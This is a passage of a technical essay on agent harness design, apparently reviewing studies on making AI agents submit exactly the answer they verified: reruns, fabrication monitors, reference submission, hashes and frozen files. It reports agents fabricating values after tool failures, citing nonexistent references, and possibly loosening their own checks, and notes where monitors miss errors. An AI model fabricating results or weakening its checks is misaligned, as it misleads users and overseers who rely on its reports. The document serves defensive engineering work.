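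Whether a second look helps probably depends on whether it adds new information. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model tables of five candidates and asked whether exactly one qualified. In 64 cases, the table lacked a value that could change the answer, and the model could look it up with one tool call. In 21 of those cases, the model named a candidate without looking it up, and it was wrong in 10 and right by luck in 11.

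An automatic rule then repaired these unsupported claims without needing the hidden correct answer. A program tried every value the missing field could have and worked out the correct answer for each. If the answers differed, the model's claim had no support, so the program looked up the value and gave it to the model. With the 21 lookups this added, the model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 that had been right by luck, raising the number of correct answers from 54 to 64. When Bronder gave the model an extra turn on the same 21 cases without new information, it changed none of its answers.

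This was a small test with one model on artificial tasks. It found no harm in 11 cases, but the true rate of harm could still be as high as 24%. A later experiment, in which the model kept 33 of 33 claims after seeing evidence for them, lowers that limit to about 9%. Bronder also tested Gemma 4, but it always made the lookup, so there was nothing to repair. The rule needs a program that can list every possible value and solve the task for each one, which few real tasks allow. None of the 21 claims was a mismatch between a checked answer and a submitted one, because the model had checked nothing before it answered.

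After a mismatch, the evidence is already in the conversation, so rereading has a better chance of working than Bronder's empty turn did. But using the harness to tell the model that the submitted list ends in 12 and the checked list in 11 will probably help more than using it to ask whether the model is sure.

### Rerunning the check on the parsed submission

The harness can save the model's check as a function and run it again on the value the grader will receive. In the number puzzle, a submission of [0,1,4,9,12] would fail, and the harness could return the repeated differences to the model and let it try again. The rerun would also catch a list that a length limit cut short, or a sentence that the parser reduced to the number 10. It would accept [0,2,7,10,11], the mirror image of the checked answer, which is usually what the developer wants. This takes one more run of an existing test.

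The harness should save the check at the moment it passes, or the model could loosen it later. The harness must also confirm what the rerun tested. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes tests that ran on an outdated copy of the code and a judge that received only part of a change. Their verdicts gave no information about the work. The paper proposes storing every verdict with the environment and the versions of the work and the checker, and allowing "indeterminate" as a result.

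It also warns against repeating a check until it passes without recording the attempts. If a wrong answer passes an unreliable test one time in ten, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

Many answers, such as a figure an agent reports in a sentence, come without a check that a harness could rerun. Software can instead compare the figure with what the tools returned. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested this on 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server. The study used nine kinds of fault, including timeouts, refused permissions, locked databases and incomplete data. Some faults could clear if the agent tried again, while others were permanent and forced it to get the data another way. Four agents made 2,100 runs, each with a planned fault.

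Their monitor tests the final answer in stages:

1. Code extracts the main values from the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. If the answer has no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the number from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before any rejection at the first stage, so that a correct total doesn't look invented.
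4. A language model judges whether the answer addresses the question that was asked.

A rejected answer goes back to the agent, which may revise and resubmit it once. The monitor also watches the run and can send the agent advice after an error. In the table of outcomes, "fabricated" means the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

| Outcome | No monitor | Monitor without stage 4 | Full monitor |
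|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Reported failure or gave no result | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

The supervision took an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, compared with the agent's own 11 steps. The final checks account for at most one of these calls. The monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was stronger than any of the agents, so its advice during the run may explain part of the improvement. The study did not test the final checks alone, so its results don't separate their effect from that of the advice.

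Telling agents to report missing data and never invent a value lowered fabrication to 13.7%, with almost no change in correct answers. This instruction achieved a little over half of the full monitor's reduction and needed no extra calls, but it did not improve correct recovery.

The monitor helped least when a tool returned incomplete data that looked complete, reducing fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue. The actual total was 48,750. The answer matched the tool output, so comparing the two could not reveal the error.

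The first stage would also miss most copying slips in a list, because it rejects an answer only when *none* of its values appears in the tool output. It would let [0,1,4,9,12] through, for example, because four of the five numbers appear there. To catch mismatches, a harness has to compare the whole submission with the candidate that passed.

### Submitting by reference

Passing by copy means giving the model data as text and having it write text back. Passing by reference gives the model a short name for an object that stays in the program's memory. In the puzzle, the model would submit the name `best_list`, and the harness would fetch the list. The model would type the same few characters whether the list had five numbers or 500.

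*Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (Cheng, Weber and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods. It introduces Nightjar, a system in which plain-language instructions can read and change the variables of the surrounding Python program. One experiment used a network of 25 papers and the citations between them, with six requests such as adding a citation. In the copying version, the model had to write out the entire updated network to add one citation. That version passed 33% of the tests and took 31.3 seconds on average, while Nightjar passed 83% and took 77.2 seconds.

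The next test used larger versions of the network. Copying was generally faster and cheaper below 100 papers, but above 1,000 papers the text no longer fitted in the model's input, so the copying version failed on every request. Nightjar could still answer them because it read only the parts it needed.

On a wider set of 25 programs, the gains were smaller.

| Model | Copying: tests passed | Copying: time | Nightjar: tests passed | Nightjar: time |
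|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% | 8.0 s | 85% | 25.9 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 4.5 s | 78% | 19.6 s |
| gpt-oss 20B | 68% | 5.3 s | 40% | 36.5 s |

Nightjar also lets the model work in several steps and run Python, so references alone don't explain the gains. An earlier version that used references but could not run Python passed only 60% of the tests with Sonnet 4 and 61% with GPT-4.1, well below the rates with copying. The small gpt-oss model did worse with Nightjar because the system needs a model that can manage many tool calls.

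No method of passing data could prevent most of the remaining errors. Sonnet 4 fell short of a perfect score in 43 of 125 runs, and Cheng and colleagues attribute 41 of those to wrong reasoning or arithmetic. In one failed run, an agent had to record that paper 5 cites paper 14. Although it had access to the real object, it checked whether paper 14 cites paper 5, found that link already there, and finished without adding anything.

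*Recursive Language Models* (2025) lets a model submit its final answer by reference. The model can either type its answer into a command called FINAL or give FINAL_VAR the name of the variable that stores it. Naming a variable should rule out copying errors, but the model has to use the commands correctly. In training runs recorded from Qwen3-Coder, 16% of turns misused FINAL and 13% misused FINAL_VAR. The model often put a variable's name into FINAL, which would submit the word `best_list` instead of the list. The researchers wrote a program to repair such mistakes before training a smaller model on the runs.

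In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction of *Recursive Language Models*, Kimi K2 frequently returned the Python command that would print its answer instead of the answer itself. A harness can easily catch many of these errors by rejecting any variable name it can't find and asking the model to confirm a typed answer that matches the name of a stored variable.

Submission by reference also requires a place to store the object. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes agents that work on live Python objects throughout. But FrontierMath's Python tool keeps no variables between calls, so its harness would have to start storing them.

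A stored object can also change between the check and the submission. If the model tests `best_list` and then appends a number to it, the check no longer applies, even though the name is the same. A reference to a read-only copy avoids this. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents on different machines, uses such references to pass an approved output into the next turn of a conversation without anyone uploading it again.

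### Matching hashes

If the model has to type its answer, the harness can still compare it with the candidate that passed the check. When a candidate passes, the harness puts it in canonical form and stores its hash. It then canonicalizes and hashes the parsed submission the same way, and rejects it if the hashes differ.

*GlucoAgent* (2026), an agent that forecasts blood glucose, implements part of this design in its harness. The harness gives each program that finishes successfully a reference containing a hash of the case, the program's code and its result. The model must cite at least one such reference when it submits a forecast, and the harness rejects any reference it did not issue. Over 576 forecasts, it rejected 39 submissions from 24 of them. In 38 of these submissions, the model had cited a reference that did not exist, and in the other it had cited the same reference twice. The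 harness accepted all 24 forecasts on a later attempt.

The hash prevents the model from reusing a reference from another case or attaching it to another program, but it does not cover the submitted numbers. The model could run a program that prints one forecast, cite that program correctly and submit a different forecast. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) has a similar gap. Its gate accepts a research claim only if the recorded run exists and has finished, the required files are there and any required measurements are in the expected range. These checks do not establish that the wording of the claim agrees with the record. To prevent mismatches, the hash has to cover the candidate answer.

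The model should not have to type the hash, either. It may have invented the 38 false references or miscopied real ones, and a harness that looks up the stored hash itself prevents both errors.

Matching hashes is stricter than rerunning the check because it rejects the mirror-image list, even though that list is also a correct answer. For a puzzle with a quick, complete check, rerunning the check is better. A hash is more useful when the check takes hours or gives varying results, or when the purpose is to find out whether the model submits what it checked.

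### Freezing the files

For work that consists of files, the harness can save a read-only copy when a check passes and send that copy to the grader. In the two failed Astropy runs, the saved copy would have included the missing parser table.

The harness should save a read-only copy of the answer before running the check, because some checks change the work. It should then run the check on a second copy and submit the saved one if the check passes. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, an agent left test content on its live branches, and a copy made after that test would have included the test content.

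*WebAnything* (2026), in which agents rebuild parts of real websites, follows much the same order. One agent builds a candidate and the software freezes it. A second agent, which cannot edit the frozen version, then tests it. If the first agent changes anything in response, the software freezes the new version, and the second agent reruns the affected tests along with others to check for new damage. This guarantees that every finding is about a known version, but each change requires more testing.

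### Objections to strict gates

A strict gate can reject a late correction that was justified. Earlier, $a$ was the share of checked candidates that are correct, $h$ the share of correct ones that the model spoils, and $g$ the share of wrong ones that it replaces with right answers. A gate that always submits the checked candidate scores $a$, so it raises the score only if

$$ah > (1-a)g, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{g}{h} < \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

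If 95% of the candidates that pass are correct, the gate helps unless the model repairs wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. If only 52% are correct, as in the terminal tasks that Luo and colleagues studied, the model would do better without the gate if it repaired wrong answers at more than about 1.1 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones.

A gate should require the model to submit its latest checked candidate, but let it replace that candidate at any time. If the model finds a mistake, it can correct the answer and run the check again. If the check was wrong, the model can write a new one, and the harness should keep both checks. Some corrections will fail any check the model can write, for instance because it has only just noticed that it misread the question. The harness could accept such a correction once, with a written reason that someone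 can review later.

Letting a model try again does not recover every correct answer that was wrongly rejected. An early version of the monitor that Kaynar and colleagues built used a language model to judge whether each answer looked fabricated. Its 118 rejections included 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. They replaced this with the staged checks, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still recovered correctly 5.7 percentage points less often with the new monitor than with none, while its fabrications fell by 6.9 points. The recalculation stage had misinterpreted the requirements of some tasks and rejected some correct answers. Tests of a gate need to include runs that were already correct, as well as failures.

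A gate can also commit the model to a candidate that passed only a weak check. When labelling agents' checks, Luo and colleagues counted a successful narrow check as a pass even if it did not cover every requirement. That standard is reasonable for describing what the agent saw, but a gate that used it would approve a wrong candidate almost half the time. Training a model behind such a gate could also teach it to write easy checks.

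But most of those wrong candidates would reach the grader without a gate too. The gate adds harm only when the model would otherwise have replaced a wrong candidate with a right one, which lowers the score by at most $(1-a)g$. It is better to improve the check before the gate closes, for example by having a separate critic test the frozen version. On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that average accuracy rose from 62.7% with one round of criticism to 65.6% with two, but only to 66.1% with four. Developers should also avoid calling an answer "verified" when the gate has established only that it is the one the model tested.

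For evaluations, the most important objection to a gate is that it can hide a fault in the model. With a single attempt per forecast, *GlucoAgent* would have failed to submit 24 of its 576 forecasts, or about 4%. Its accuracy figures alone would not show this, because the harness let the model try again. Someone who used the same model in a harness without that protection could see unexpected failures.

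To avoid hiding the fault, the harness can save and grade the first submission before the gate acts on it. The developer can then report that score next to the final one, with the number of refusals. First submissions may still differ from those in an ordinary run if the model has been told it will get another attempt, so at least some runs should have no gate. The purpose of the evaluation determines which score to emphasize. If customers will only use the model with the gate, the score with the gate describes what they will get. If the evaluation compares models, the gate should be the same for all of them, and the score without it shows which models needed it.
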